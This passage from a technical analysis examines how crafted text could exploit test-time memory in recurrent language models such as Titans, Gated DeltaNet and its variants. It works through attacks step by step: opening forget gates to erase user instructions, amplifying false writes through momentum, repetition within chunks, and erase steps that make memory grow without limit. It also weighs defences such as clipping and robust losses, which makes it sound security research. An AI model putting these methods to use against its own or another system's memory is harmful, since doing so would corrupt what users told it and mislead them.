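Mamba's gate is a learned function of the token, as is α in Titans and Gated DeltaNet, so those models share the exposure of a forget gate that inputs can control. Because Mamba's gate does not measure surprise, the experiments provide no evidence about large errors or forced writes. The link is closest for Gated DeltaNet, which adds the delta rule to Mamba-2's form of decay.

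Even the part that carries over doesn't show that a phrase does harm by opening the gate. The benchmark relates phrases only to answers, and the layer analysis relates them only to the size of activations. To test the gate's role, researchers would have to record the gate values while the model reads the phrase, then hold the gates at their usual level and see whether the damage disappears. They could run the same experiment on an error-correcting memory using Gated DeltaNet models with public weights.

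Some features of these memories could make clearing them more harmful than it is in Mamba. Errors are large after a reset, so an attacker who clears the memory and keeps writing gets stronger writes without having to contradict anything. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) adds separately learned gates for erasing and writing. A token that scores high on the erase gate and low on the write gate could delete a fact without replacing it, which a user would find harder to notice than a wrong answer.

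In Titans, momentum counteracts the forget gate by carrying over part of the most recent update even when α is 1, but it preserves only what the model has just read.

The results for hybrids are encouraging only for text that attention can still reach. Each benchmark prompt was short enough for Jamba's attention to reach the original abstract. If a crafted passage clears a Titans memory after the user's instructions have left the attention window, the model has no other copy of those instructions.

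## Momentum that prolongs a surprising write

A forced write in Titans can keep growing after the crafted text has ended, because momentum carries part of each update into the next one. Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can become very small after a surprising moment, and the memory could then miss the text that follows. They write in their post for Google that momentum lets the memory capture relevant later information even if those tokens are not surprising in themselves. They compare this to how people remember a whole stretch of time after a startling event because the event holds their attention.

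### What momentum carries forward

The update equation does something narrower. Suppose a surprising token has key k₁ and error e₁, the next token has key k₂ and error e₂, and there was no update before them. The two updates are then

S₁ = θ₁e₁k₁ᵀ

S₂ = η₂θ₁e₁k₁ᵀ + θ₂e₂k₂ᵀ

The second update repeats part of the first token's write at the first token's address. The second token's content enters only through its own gradient, with the same weight as without momentum. If e₂ is small, the model writes little about the second token, however surprising the first was. Momentum therefore strengthens the earlier association but does not directly store what followed it.

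Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this for memories with a linear last layer and no forget gate. Momentum multiplies the write of token i by

1 + ηᵢ₊₁ + ηᵢ₊₁ηᵢ₊₂ + …

so the values of η at later tokens determine how strong the write becomes.

Later tokens may still benefit indirectly, because Titans blends the keys of neighbouring tokens, so strengthening one write also changes what the memory returns for the next few keys. But that change follows the first token's error, which may be the wrong direction for the later tokens. In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues themselves write that Titans can miss the context because it memorizes individual tokens.

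### How far one write grows

Take the size of the first write as 1, and suppose that every later key is at a right angle to the written one, so no later error includes the write or corrects it. After n more tokens, S still contains ηⁿ of the write. By then the memory has received the amounts 1, η, η² and so on up to ηⁿ, and the forget gate has been shrinking each of them since it arrived. With constant α and η, they add up to

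((1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹ − ηⁿ⁺¹) / ((1 − α) − η)

Without decay, this approaches 1/(1 − η), which is 10 for η = 0.9. With the same η and α = 0.01, it peaks at about 7.8, about 24 tokens after the write. The table uses α = 0.01 throughout.

| Tokens after the write | No momentum | η = 0.5 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.83 | 6.46 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 7.84 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 6.60 |
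| 100 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 4.03 |

These numbers overstate the attacker's advantage, because momentum enlarges benign writes just as much. Training sets θ and η together, so a model with strong momentum may learn smaller write steps. Without decay, a write step of 0.05 with η = 0.9 has the same total effect on an isolated key as a write step of 0.5 with no momentum. If η were the same for every token, momentum would roughly preserve the balance between crafted and benign writes.

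The delay matters more to a defender. A monitor that compared the memory just before and just after each token would record a change of 1 for the crafted token, although the write eventually reaches nearly eight times that size. Most of the growth would happen while the model read harmless text. Some of Waide and Lieck's agents behaved in a way that fits this delay, recalling instructions after the waits they had trained on but failing after shorter ones. Waide and Lieck suggest that the stored signal had not had time to build up during the shorter waits.

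Momentum can also preserve a write that the forget gate alone would have mostly erased. In every successful run with momentum that Waide and Lieck examined, exactly one head kept η near 0.95. If that head also had the α of about 0.3 seen in one of these runs, the formula puts the write at 1.3 times its original size after 21 updates, whereas the forget gate alone would leave almost nothing. When η is larger than 1 − α, the write eventually fades at the rate set by η, so the forget gate's half-life doesn't describe how long the write lasts.

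*Nested Learning* (2025) describes momentum as a second memory that compresses past gradients. The forget gate shrinks M but not this second memory, S. Suppose η = 0.9 and the gate opens completely (α = 1) ten tokens after a crafted write. S then still contains 35% of the write, and so does M. If α then returns to 0.01 and the later keys do not overlap with the written one, the write in M grows back to about 2.7 times its original size. An operator who clears M between documents should therefore also clear S.

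### When later text uses the same key

If a later token has the same key, its error includes the effect of the earlier write, so the model starts to correct that write. Momentum delays the correction and then makes it overshoot. Suppose the memory correctly returns 1 for a key, a crafted token writes −1 to that key, and every later token with the key has the correct value. The next table shows the value the memory returns for the key, with a write step of 0.5 and no forget gate.

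| Correct statements after the false one | No momentum | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.96 |

With momentum, the reading gets worse after the first correct statement because the old update is still stronger than the new correction. The reading then passes 1 and reaches 2.1 before falling. Smaller write steps make the swings slower and gentler. For a single repeated key with zero initial momentum, the swings disappear only when θ is at most (1 − √η)², about 0.0026 for η = 0.9.

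An attacker could exploit the swings by choosing when to stop repeating a value. If an empty memory receives the value 1 twice at the same key, with the same settings, the reading is 1.2 and the update still carried in S is 0.7. If the following tokens have unrelated keys, nothing corrects that update, and the reading gradually rises to 7.5. If the attacker stops after five copies instead, S points the other way, and the reading gradually falls to −1.36. The attacker would need to know θ and η quite accurately to plan either result, but the swings can also cause a wrong answer without any planning.

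Chunking delays the correction further, because ten copies of a statement in one chunk all produce the same error. With a write step of 0.05 and no forgetting, the ten copies raise an empty memory's reading to half the stated value without momentum, and to about twice the stated value with η = 0.9. The model cannot begin to correct this overshoot until the next chunk.

### Text that controls its own momentum

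Titans computes η from each token, so someone who supplies the text can influence it. A token's η multiplies the previous update rather than the token's own write, so the attacker has to follow the crafted token with others that produce a high η. Without decay, 20 following tokens with η = 0.99 multiply the crafted token's write by 19. At η = 0.5, they would only double it.

According to Behrouz and colleagues, η can approach 1 when a token is highly relevant to the tokens just before it. A false statement followed by several fluent sentences on the same subject seems likely to meet that condition. Gibberish is less likely to, though someone with access to the weights could search for text of any kind that raises η.

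An attacker could also use a low η to weaken the user's writes. Suppose a user's fact would normally grow to ten times its first write at η = 0.9. If a crafted passage begins six tokens later and sets η to zero, the fact stops at 4.7 times its first write. It loses about half its eventual strength, and the attacker hasn't had to open the forget gate or touch the fact's key. This works only on very recent content, because a write that is already 50 tokens old has received nearly all its growth.

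### When momentum reduces the exposure

The learned η is also a possible defence. Behrouz and colleagues intend it to fall towards zero when the context changes, so that surprise from one subject does not affect the next. If an unrelated sentence appears in the middle of a contract, the first token after it could set η to zero, and the sentence's last write would never grow. Earlier writes in the sentence may already have grown, and lowering η does not undo that. The defence also depends on how well the trained model detects a change of subject, and it may not do so when the inserted passage imitates the contract.

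Momentum weakens the effect of text that contradicts itself, because opposing gradients partly cancel in S. Suppose an attacker alternately writes 1 and −1 at the same key, with a write step of 0.5 and no forget gate. Without momentum, the errors settle at 1.33 and each write moves the reading by 0.67. With η = 0.9, these fall to 1.15 and 0.30. A stream of contradictions would therefore score lower with momentum in a system that ranks tokens by error. Momentum does not damp consistent errors at different keys in this way.

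A different form of momentum would weaken a lone outlier as well. Many optimizers average gradients over time by giving the new one a weight of 1 − η:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − (1 − ηₜ)θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

With η = 0.9, an outlier's first write under the averaged form is a tenth as large as under the Titans rule. Without decay, the outlier's total effect approaches 1 instead of 10, and with α = 0.01 it peaks at 0.78. Compared with a rule that has no momentum, the averaged form mostly spreads the same write over a longer period. This delay is useful because later text can correct the write, or η can fall, before most of it is applied.

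Titans could learn to behave this way by keeping θ small whenever η is high, but its equations do not enforce that relationship, and the values come from different tokens. A crafted passage could produce a large θ at the false statement and then a high η in the sentences after it.

### What removing momentum costs

A designer who wanted to avoid these effects could drop momentum, but the ablation by Behrouz and colleagues shows what that would cost.

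| Memory module | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| Without the forget gate | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| Without the short convolution | 28.73 | 45.82% | 90.28% |

Removing momentum raised the error rate on the long-context test from 7.3% to 12.9%, and removing the forget gate instead raised it to 14.4%. For perplexity and reasoning, momentum mattered only slightly more than the short convolution. Behrouz and colleagues did not report a version without both momentum and the gate, so the table does not show whether one could partly replace the other. *Titans Revisited* points out that the original experiments did not isolate the contribution of the test-time updates.

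Waide and Lieck found a much larger effect in their agents. With momentum, all the runs learned to recall instructions after waits of about 50 steps, and 40% learned to recall them after waits of about 100. Without it, none succeeded at either length in the same training time. They argue that momentum mainly helps the model learn. During training, no gradients pass from one chunk to an earlier one, so the model can only learn that an early instruction matters if some trace of it is still in the memory when it is needed. If so, a developer might be able to train with strong momentum and then reduce it, but nobody has tested whether recall would survive.

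Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with a different model. Removing momentum from a simplified version of their language model improved perplexity slightly, from 16.12 to 15.97. That model uses a dot-product loss, whose gradient at the memory's output does not shrink as the memory learns, so the problem that led Behrouz and colleagues to add momentum hardly arises. That may be why the model could do without it. The result is weaker evidence about Titans, whose gradients do shrink.

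### Judging a window instead of a token

At each step, ATLAS reduces the combined error over its window of recent tokens:

Σ γᵢ‖M(kᵢ) − vᵢ‖²

The sum covers every token in the window, and γᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input. A weight of 0 removes a token from the update. The rule becomes the Titans rule when the window is one token, the weight is 1 and momentum is added.

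Both momentum and a window let an old token affect later updates, but a window also allows the old token's error to be recomputed. Suppose an outlier writes the value 1 at an unused address, with a write step of 0.5 and no forgetting. Momentum of 0.9 repeats the original error and eventually raises the reading to 5. A window of 16 tokens, with the memory updated after each one, halves the remaining error at every update and brings the reading almost exactly to 1. The window therefore stores more of the outlier than a rule with neither feature, which would leave the reading at 0.5, but the reading cannot overshoot 1.

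This advantage depends on the chunks being small. ATLAS also computes its gradients in chunks, and in a large chunk, a window of 16 could add the same uncorrected write up to 16 times.

A window gives more protection when the surrounding text contradicts the outlier at the same key. Suppose the last 16 tokens all had the value 1 at that key, and an attacker now repeats −1. Both rules in the next table have a total write step of 0.5, which the window divides equally among its 16 tokens. Neither rule uses momentum or chunks.

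| False statements in a row | Reading, single-token rule | Reading, window of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 4 | −0.88 | 0.62 |
| 8 | −0.99 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −1.00 | −0.88 |

A single false statement barely changes the reading, because the 15 true ones in the window outweigh it. About nine false statements bring the reading to zero, and a run of 16 replaces every true statement in the window. A real document would rarely repeat a fact at the same key so often within a few tokens. A fact the user stated once, 1,000 tokens earlier, is no longer in the window and cannot outweigh any false statements.

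The weights could improve on this simple average by giving a suspicious token a low γ. They could also do worse than the average, because the model computes them from the input and an attacker might find text that lowers the weight of the user's sentences.

Windows also improve performance, which gives designers a reason to use them apart from security. Reducing the ATLAS window to a single token raised perplexity from 19.97 to 21.98 and lowered reasoning accuracy from 52.77% to 49.26%. Longer windows improved the results further, which Behrouz and colleagues attribute mainly to the weights that prune irrelevant tokens.

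ATLAS still applies momentum to the combined gradient, before a step called Muon that reshapes the update. OmegaNet, a related model from the same paper, uses the window with ordinary gradient descent and no momentum. At 760 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 19.16 on Wikipedia text, compared with 20.04 for the Titans memory module, and its average accuracy was one percentage point higher. OmegaNet also lengthens its keys to increase capacity, so the window may not account for all of the improvement. But the comparison suggests that a designer could remove momentum, and the delayed growth that comes with it, without making the model worse than Titans.

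## Step sizes that keep the memory stable

A large write step can make a memory overshoot even without momentum. Under the delta rule, a token changes the memory by βekᵀ, which moves the reading at its own key by β|k|²e. The error that remains is

e′ = (1 − β|k|²)e

For keys of length one, each repetition of the same key and value multiplies the error by 1 − β. The table shows what an initially empty memory returns as the text repeats the value 1.

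| β | After 1 write | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | −1.25 | 4.38 | −4.06 |

The error shrinks only if β|k|² lies between 0 and 2. Hartl and colleagues prove a matching condition for their rule, with |k|²|v|² in place of |k|².

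A write multiplies whatever the memory already held along k by the same factor, 1 − β, and leaves everything at right angles to k unchanged. When β is between 0 and 2, the write never enlarges the part along k, though it reverses that part's sign if β is above 1. When β is above 2, every write enlarges that part.

New values still add to the memory, so it can grow slowly even when every write is stable. For β up to 1, the sum of the memory's squared entries rises by at most β|v|² per token. If no value is longer than V, the size of an initially empty memory after T tokens is at most V√(βT). This bound still allows attacks such as the earlier one with two conflicting keys, which raised one reading to 4.47. Hartl and colleagues prove that the expected size of their memory stays below a constant however long the text is. Their proof assumes that tokens are drawn independently from one fixed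 distribution, which may not hold for crafted text.

Forgetting also affects the limit. Gated DeltaNet forgets before it measures the error. *MIRA* (2026) shows that, in the notation used here, the model multiplies content along the key by (1 − α)(1 − β), so forgetting damps any overshoot. Titans measures the error first, so its factor is 1 − α − θ and the limit on θ falls to 2 − α. With α = 0.9 and θ = 1.5, the factor is −1.4, so a token that opens the forget gate could make a stable write step unstable.

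Momentum raises the limit. For one repeated key and constant settings, the swings eventually die out if

θ < (2 − α)(1 + η)

This gives 3.8 for η = 0.9 and no forgetting. But a reading can swing widely before it settles, as in the earlier example where θ was only 0.5.

### Why designers normalize keys

Without normalization, an attacker could look for text that produces a long key. If β = 0.5 and the key has length 3, β|k|² is 4.5, and each repetition multiplies the error by −3.5. When keys are normalized to length one, only β matters, and most models compute β with a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

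*Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, does both. No text can cause an unstable write in those 48 layers, whatever key or write step it leads to.

The guarantee is weaker for a deeper memory, whose last layer receives the activations φ(k) instead of the key. There, θ|φ(k)|² must stay below 2, so activations of length 3 would require θ below 0.22.

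### Overshooting on purpose

Some designers deliberately let β reach 2. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) explain why, using the example of parity, the task of determining whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A memory can solve parity by flipping the sign of a stored number each time the input is a 1, which requires a factor of −1 and therefore β = 2. They prove that finite-precision linear recurrent models cannot solve parity for sequences of every length if their updates can only shrink or preserve content without reversing its sign.

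The change only doubles β. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DeltaNet's parity score rose from 0.017 to 1.000, and its score on simple modular arithmetic rose from 0.314 to 0.971. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably at the same learning rate. Their perplexity during training was slightly worse than the originals', but DeltaNet's perplexity on code and mathematics improved. *DeltaProduct* (2025) adds that a single layer with doubled β can track any series of swaps between two items.

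The wider range lets an attacker force a larger write with the same error. Suppose the memory returns 1 and the crafted text carries the value −1. After the write, the memory returns −1 if β = 1, but −3 if β = 2. With β = 2, a second copy of the text would bring the output back to 1, so an attacker would have to control the number of repetitions.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* optionally lets the erase gate go up to 2 while keeping the write gate at or below 1. With both gates at their maximum, the reading in this example would become −2. A token with an erase gate of 2 and a write gate of 0 could also reverse the sign of a stored value without adding anything new.

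### A step that adjusts to the key

A designer can instead choose an update that is stable for keys of any length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, define the new memory as the matrix M that minimizes

|M − Mₜ₋₁|² + β|Mk − v|²

The first term penalizes changes to the memory, and the second penalizes the error that remains after the write. (In the full model, β can differ between components of the value.) The solution is a delta-rule write with the step

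ε = β/(1 + β k·k)

The remaining error is e/(1 + β|k|²). It always has the same sign as the original error and is never larger, so the reading cannot overshoot. With β = 0.5 and a key of length 3, 18% of the error remains, whereas the ordinary rule would multiply the original error by −3.5. This update is called an implicit step because the error it uses depends on the memory it produces.

The step also limits the size of each write. The change to the memory has size β|k||e|/(1 + β|k|²), which is at most half the length of the error when β is below 1. Under the ordinary rule, the change grows with the key's length. But a longer key still replaces more of the value stored at its address. With β close to 1, a key of length 1 removes about half of the old value, and a key of length 3 removes about 90%.

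Liu, Wang and colleagues found the exact update hard to compute in parallel, so the trained models use an approximation. The approximation multiplies the part of the memory for each key component kⱼ by 1 − εkⱼ². This factor cannot make any stored number grow, but the update no longer corrects the memory's errors exactly.

Suppose a key of length one has two equal components, β is close to 1, and the memory already returns the correct value 1. The exact rule would leave the reading at 1. The approximation keeps 0.75 of it and adds 0.5, which gives 1.25, and further repetition moves the reading towards 2. For a key with m nonzero components, the reading slowly approaches m times the stated value. An attacker could therefore inflate a reading by repetition, much as in an additive memory.

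Longhorn has this stability and still performed better than Mamba at 1.3 billion parameters. It also handled texts 16 times as long as those it was trained on, with little rise in perplexity. It has no separate forget gate for an attacker to open, because how much a token erases depends on its key and β.

### Repetition within a chunk

These limits assume that the memory changes after every token. When n copies of a token share a chunk and therefore the same error e, their writes add up to nβe at that key, and the remaining error is

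e′ = (1 − nβ)e

At β = 0.5, four identical tokens processed one at a time move a reading from 0 to 0.94 of its target, but processing them in one chunk moves it to 2.0 times the target. With n identical tokens in a chunk, the reading overshoots if nβ is above 1, and the error shrinks only if nβ is below 2. Five copies per chunk act like a single write with β = 2.5, so over successive chunks the reading would follow the last row of the first table.

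The next table gives the limits when identical tokens fill a whole chunk.

| Tokens in the chunk | Largest β without overshoot | Errors grow above this β |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| 2,048 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |

In the test-time-training layers Hu measured, the largest typical write step was 0.042. With chunks of 16, the size used in the original layers, nβ is 0.67, which is safe. With chunks of 256, it would be about 11. A model trained with larger chunks would probably learn smaller steps, but its training text would rarely contain a chunk filled with one repeated phrase.

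The copies need not be exact. If every pair among n keys has overlap c, the quantity that must stay below 2 is

β(1 + (n − 1)c)

Sixteen keys with overlaps of 0.5 exceed the limit at β = 0.24. An attacker could therefore use varied sentences on one subject, which would look less suspicious than one repeated sentence. Ouyang and colleagues blamed the same kind of accumulation for their model's collapse on long-context tests.

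These figures are calculated for rules that compute all of a chunk's gradients from the memory at the start of the chunk, as Titans and the test-time-training layers do. Delta-rule models can avoid the problem with an exact method introduced by Yang, Wang and colleagues in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. For each chunk, the method solves a set of equations in which each token's correction accounts for the earlier ones. Four identical tokens with β = 0.5 then bring the reading to 0.94, the same as if the model had read them one at a time. The method requires the correction to be a linear function of the memory, so it does not directly apply to a memory with several nonlinear layers.

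### When erasing enlarges the memory

The delta rule is stable partly because it reads old content and removes it along the same key, k. Gated DeltaNet-2 instead reads the old content with a second vector, a, which it gets by multiplying each component of k by its own erase gate, between 0 and 1. It still subtracts the result along k, so erasing multiplies the memory by I − akᵀ.

Suppose the memory holds the value 1 along a direction perpendicular to k and nothing along k, and the vector a has a component γ in that perpendicular direction. The erase step reads γ and subtracts it along k. This leaves the original value in place and adds an entry of −γ along k. The memory's squared size therefore rises from 1 to 1 + γ², although the token was only supposed to erase.

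In November 2026, *KDA+* worked out how large this effect can be. If μ is the dot product of a and k, and γ is the length of the part of a perpendicular to k, the most that one erase step can enlarge the memory is the factor

½(√(μ² + γ²) + √((2 − μ)² + γ²))

The factor is 1 when γ is zero, meaning that a and k point along the same line, and greater than 1 otherwise. For a key of length one, γ equals the standard deviation of the erase gates, weighted by the squares of the key's components, so it measures how unevenly the token erases. A single step can therefore enlarge the memory by at most about 15.5%. Letting the gates go up to 2, as the optional version does, would allow more growth.

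#### Growth without further writes

An increase of a few percent becomes serious when it recurs at every token. *KDA+* proves that one finite write can grow without limit even if nothing more is written. Its example alternates two kinds of token. The first has key (2, 1)/√5 and erase gate (0.2, 0.8), and the second has key (1, 2)/√5 and erase gate (0.8, 0.2). The memory also forgets 1% at each token.

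For both kinds of token, μ is 0.32 and γ is 0.24, so an erase step can enlarge the memory by 4.9%. The first kind turns the stored content towards the direction that the second enlarges, and the second turns it back. Including the 1% decay, each pair of tokens multiplies the memory's size by 1.0775. The memory doubles about every 19 tokens and would overflow 32-bit arithmetic after about 2,400 tokens.

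Repeating just one of these tokens would not do this. The memory might grow briefly, but the decay would eventually shrink it, so a designer who tested each kind of token by repeating it would miss the danger.

#### What happened in training

KDA+ trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models with about 1.6 billion parameters on sequences of about 64,000 tokens. Some had only recurrent layers, while others had one full-attention layer for every three recurrent ones. The table shows how many runs ended because the training loss was no longer a valid number.

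| Kind of run | Recurrent models | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Post-training from random weights | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Post-training after successful pretraining | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In total, 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs from random weights failed. One of the hybrid post-training failures was a rerun, with the same random seeds, of a run that had finished, so the exact failure rate is uncertain. Attention layers evidently did not prevent the failures.

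To find the cause, the researchers replayed the text that had ended one of the pretraining runs. In the Gated DeltaNet-2 head they examined, the memory kept growing until it overflowed at token 52,736, and the invalid numbers spread to the model's output. The memory still grew when they removed all writes after the first 64 tokens but kept the same keys and gates. The memories of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention shrank when tested on the same text at the same stage of training. Almost 90% of the tokens in the Gated DeltaNet-2 head could enlarge some part of the memory, even after decay. The largest growth factor was 1.135, close to the theoretical maximum.

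The memory became useless for storage well before it overflowed. The researchers divided its total squared size by the squared size of its strongest direction. This ratio is large when the memory holds many independent items and 1 when a single direction accounts for everything. It quickly fell almost to 1. When the ratio is that low, nearly every query returns the same value vector at different strengths, and the facts stored earlier are lost among the rounding errors.

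Some runs came close to overflowing without any visible failure. One that finished pretraining recorded an entry of 3.157 × 10³⁶, about a hundredth of the 32-bit maximum. Its loss remained finite, so an operator watching only the loss would have had little warning.

Kozyrev and Maiboroda ran into a different memory fault that was also hard to see in average prediction scores. A software mismatch gave their compressed Qwen model the wrong gate values. Its perplexity at 32,000 tokens was 6.86 instead of 10.84, which looked like an improvement, but its accuracy on a mathematics competition was 80.8% instead of 86.7%.

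#### Could someone cause this on purpose?

The failures in *KDA+* arose on ordinary training data, and nobody is known to have produced one deliberately. In the proof, keys and gates can be chosen freely, but an attacker can choose only tokens and would need text whose erase steps keep reinforcing one another over hundreds or thousands of tokens. An attacker with the weights could search for such text, and the replay suggests that it might closely resemble ordinary documents.

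The replayed model had completed only 2,057 of 39,473 training steps, so its failure does not show that a finished model would overflow. All five models that went on to post-training completed it, with largest recorded entries between 159 and about 7.6 × 10¹¹. If a released model did overflow, its output would probably be unusable until a reset cleared the memory. An attacker who stopped short of overflow could do less obvious damage by leaving the memory with a single dominant direction.

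### Repairing the erase step

KDA+, the replacement model, splits each erase gate evenly between reading and removal. It multiplies each component of the key by the square root of its gate to get a vector u, then erases by multiplying the memory by I − uuᵀ. Reading and removal use the same direction again, and u is never longer than 1, so an erase step cannot increase the memory's norm. Sun, Hu and colleagues had already used the same scaling in *FG²-GDN* (2026), mainly because it let them keep an efficient training method.

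On its own, this repair would stop the model from writing wherever an erase gate is close to zero. KDA+ therefore adds a second write along k − u and scales it in each channel by √(1 − d²), where d is the fraction of the channel that survives forgetting. The extra write is large only where forgetting has made room for it. If no value is longer than V and the memory starts empty, its size after T tokens is at most

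V√(3T/2)

For V = 1 and 65,536 tokens, the limit is about 314. Without the scaling by √(1 − d²), the worst case would grow in proportion to T.

*KDA+* compares the new model with two other repairs. D-Clip makes the memory forget more whenever an erase step could enlarge it, and β-Guard makes the erase gates more even. The table shows results for the purely recurrent models, each trained once. RULER is the set of long-context tests described earlier.

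| Model | RULER average at 128,000 tokens | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 4.82 | 7.804 |
| With D-Clip | 7.02 | 7.871 |
| With β-Guard | 10.82 | 7.806 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 9.96 | 7.677 |
| KDA+ | 11.62 | 7.759 |

Designers can make the erase step stable without giving up recall. β-Guard scored highest among the hybrids at this length, with 10.52 compared with 8.78 for KDA+. Kimi Delta Attention, which uses the same gate for erasing and writing, never had this stability problem and had the lowest perplexity among the recurrent models.

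D-Clip could allow a different attack, in which text that would have made the original model's memory explode might make this model forget. To cancel growth by a factor of 1.135, D-Clip must keep no more than 88% of the memory at that token. Ten such tokens would leave at most 28% of any content that the erase steps did not enlarge.

### What a stable memory still loses

Kozyrev and Maiboroda measured how a stable memory recovers from a disturbance. They changed the memories of five Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen by 1% at token 1,024 and let the model continue reading. The disturbance fell to 37% of its original size within 80 to 1,382 tokens, and to a tenth within about 2,900. The forget gates in these layers were nearly closed and, on their own, would have let the disturbance last for tens of thousands of tokens. It faded sooner because later writes kept replacing what the memory held along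 their keys.

A forced write and a user's fact could both fade in the same way. The test used a general disturbance, though, and either might last longer if later text seldom used its key.

The experiment also suggests that the write step is a less sensitive target than the forget gate. Random changes of 1% in β altered the memory by only 0.4%, because later writes corrected the mistakes, but the memory changed by 22% when the fraction kept by the forget gate changed by 0.1%. When a gate keeps almost everything, a tiny change in that fraction has a large effect on how long content lasts. The functions that compute the gate reduce this sensitivity, so an 11% error in the gate's input changed the memory by 3.6%.

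The stability limits don't prevent overwriting. A write with β = 1 is stable but completely replaces the stored value. The 64 writes that erased a 64-dimensional memory in the earlier calculation all used β = 1, so a monitor that checked for unstable steps would have accepted them.

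## Clipping, robust losses and normalized updates

The stability limits restrict the write step but not the error, so a stable write can still be large. To limit the effect of a single input, a designer could clip the gradient, choose a loss whose gradient stops growing once the error is large, normalize the update, or make the write step depend on how well established the stored content is. Researchers developed the memory versions of these methods to improve accuracy or stability. Searches found no test of any of them against crafted text, so their value as defences has to be inferred from the formulas.

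### Clipping the gradient

Clipping replaces the gradient g with

g · min(1, c/|g|)

Clipping leaves a gradient shorter than c unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length c without changing its direction. One token can then change the memory by at most θc, and N tokens by at most Nθc. Clipping still lets doubtful inputs update the memory, unlike a confidence threshold in an adapting classifier, which skips them.

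Suppose the memory returns 0 for a key and the text gives the value 10, with step size θ = 0.5 and clipping threshold c = 1. The first write moves the returned value to 5 without clipping, but only to 0.5 with it. Reaching 5 with clipping takes ten writes, whether the text is an attack or a genuine rare fact. Getting within 1 of the stated value takes 18 writes instead of four.

Real errors are usually much smaller than 10. If values and readings have length one, errors are at most 2, so a limit of c = 1 would at most halve a write. Shrinking the largest writes tenfold would require c = 0.2, which would also shrink many ordinary writes.

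Developers routinely clip gradients in the outer loop. For example, Bui and colleagues trained their Kalman Delta Networks with a limit of 1.0. That setting has no effect on memory writes after release, so a limit on them has to be part of the inner update rule.

With momentum, the effect of clipping depends on where the model applies it. Take the same example with η = 0.9, no forgetting and later keys at right angles to the first. If the model clips the gradient before adding it to S, the write grows from 0.5 to 5 in total. If it clips only the amount it adds to the memory at each token, S starts at 5, and the model adds the maximum of 0.5 for 22 tokens and then smaller amounts, for a total of about 16. Without any clipping, the total is 50.

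Clipping the summed gradient of a chunk raises a similar problem. Suppose a chunk has 16 tokens with keys at right angles, and 15 of them have gradients of length 1 while a crafted one has length 10. The sum has length 10.7. If the model clips it to 4, the length that 16 ordinary tokens would produce, every write in the chunk shrinks to 37% of its size. The 15 genuine tokens lose most of their effect, and the crafted token's write is still ten times as large as any of theirs. Clipping each token's gradient separately avoids this.

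If the clipping limit adapts to the text, an attacker could raise it. Suppose the limit is twice the running average of clipped gradient lengths, and each new token has a weight of 1% in that average. Text whose gradients stay exactly at the limit raises the average by 1% per token, so the limit doubles about every 70 tokens.

In a deeper memory, clipping limits the change in the weights but not the change in the output. In the earlier example, where the memory multiplies its key by two weights in turn, a gradient step of length 0.1 moves the output by 0.14 if both weights are 1 and by 0.28 if both are 2. An attacker who first enlarges the memory's weights would therefore change the output more with each clipped write.

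### Losses that penalize large errors less

The Google team behind Titans proposed MIRAS, a framework that describes a memory by its structure, loss, forgetting rule and update algorithm. In their post on Titans and MIRAS, Behrouz and colleagues argue that the usual losses, squared error and the dot product, can make models sensitive to outliers. Of the three models they built with other choices, Yaad is the most relevant to forced writes. They designed it to react less to isolated mistakes, such as a single typo in a large document.

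Yaad uses a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

½|e|² if |e| ≤ δ

δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise

The gradient of this loss with respect to the memory's output has length |e| for errors up to δ and length δ for larger ones. For a linear memory with keys of length one, this is equivalent to clipping the gradient at c = δ. The ten-write calculation therefore still applies, and updates from a stream of moderate errors, each no larger than δ, are not reduced.

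The two can differ if a designer applies the Huber loss to each component of the error separately. With δ = 1, an error of length 10 in a single component would shrink to 1, but an error of the same length spread evenly over 100 components would not change, because each component is only 1. An attacker would then look for text whose value differs from the stored one in many components.

Some losses used in robust statistics go further and shrink the gradient when the error is very large. One has the gradient e/(1 + e²), which is 0.5 for an error of 1 and about 0.1 for an error of 10, so an input with a very large error changes the memory less than one with a moderate error. But a true statement with an error of 10 would need roughly 100 repetitions at θ = 0.5 to bring the error down to 1, compared with 18 under the Huber loss.

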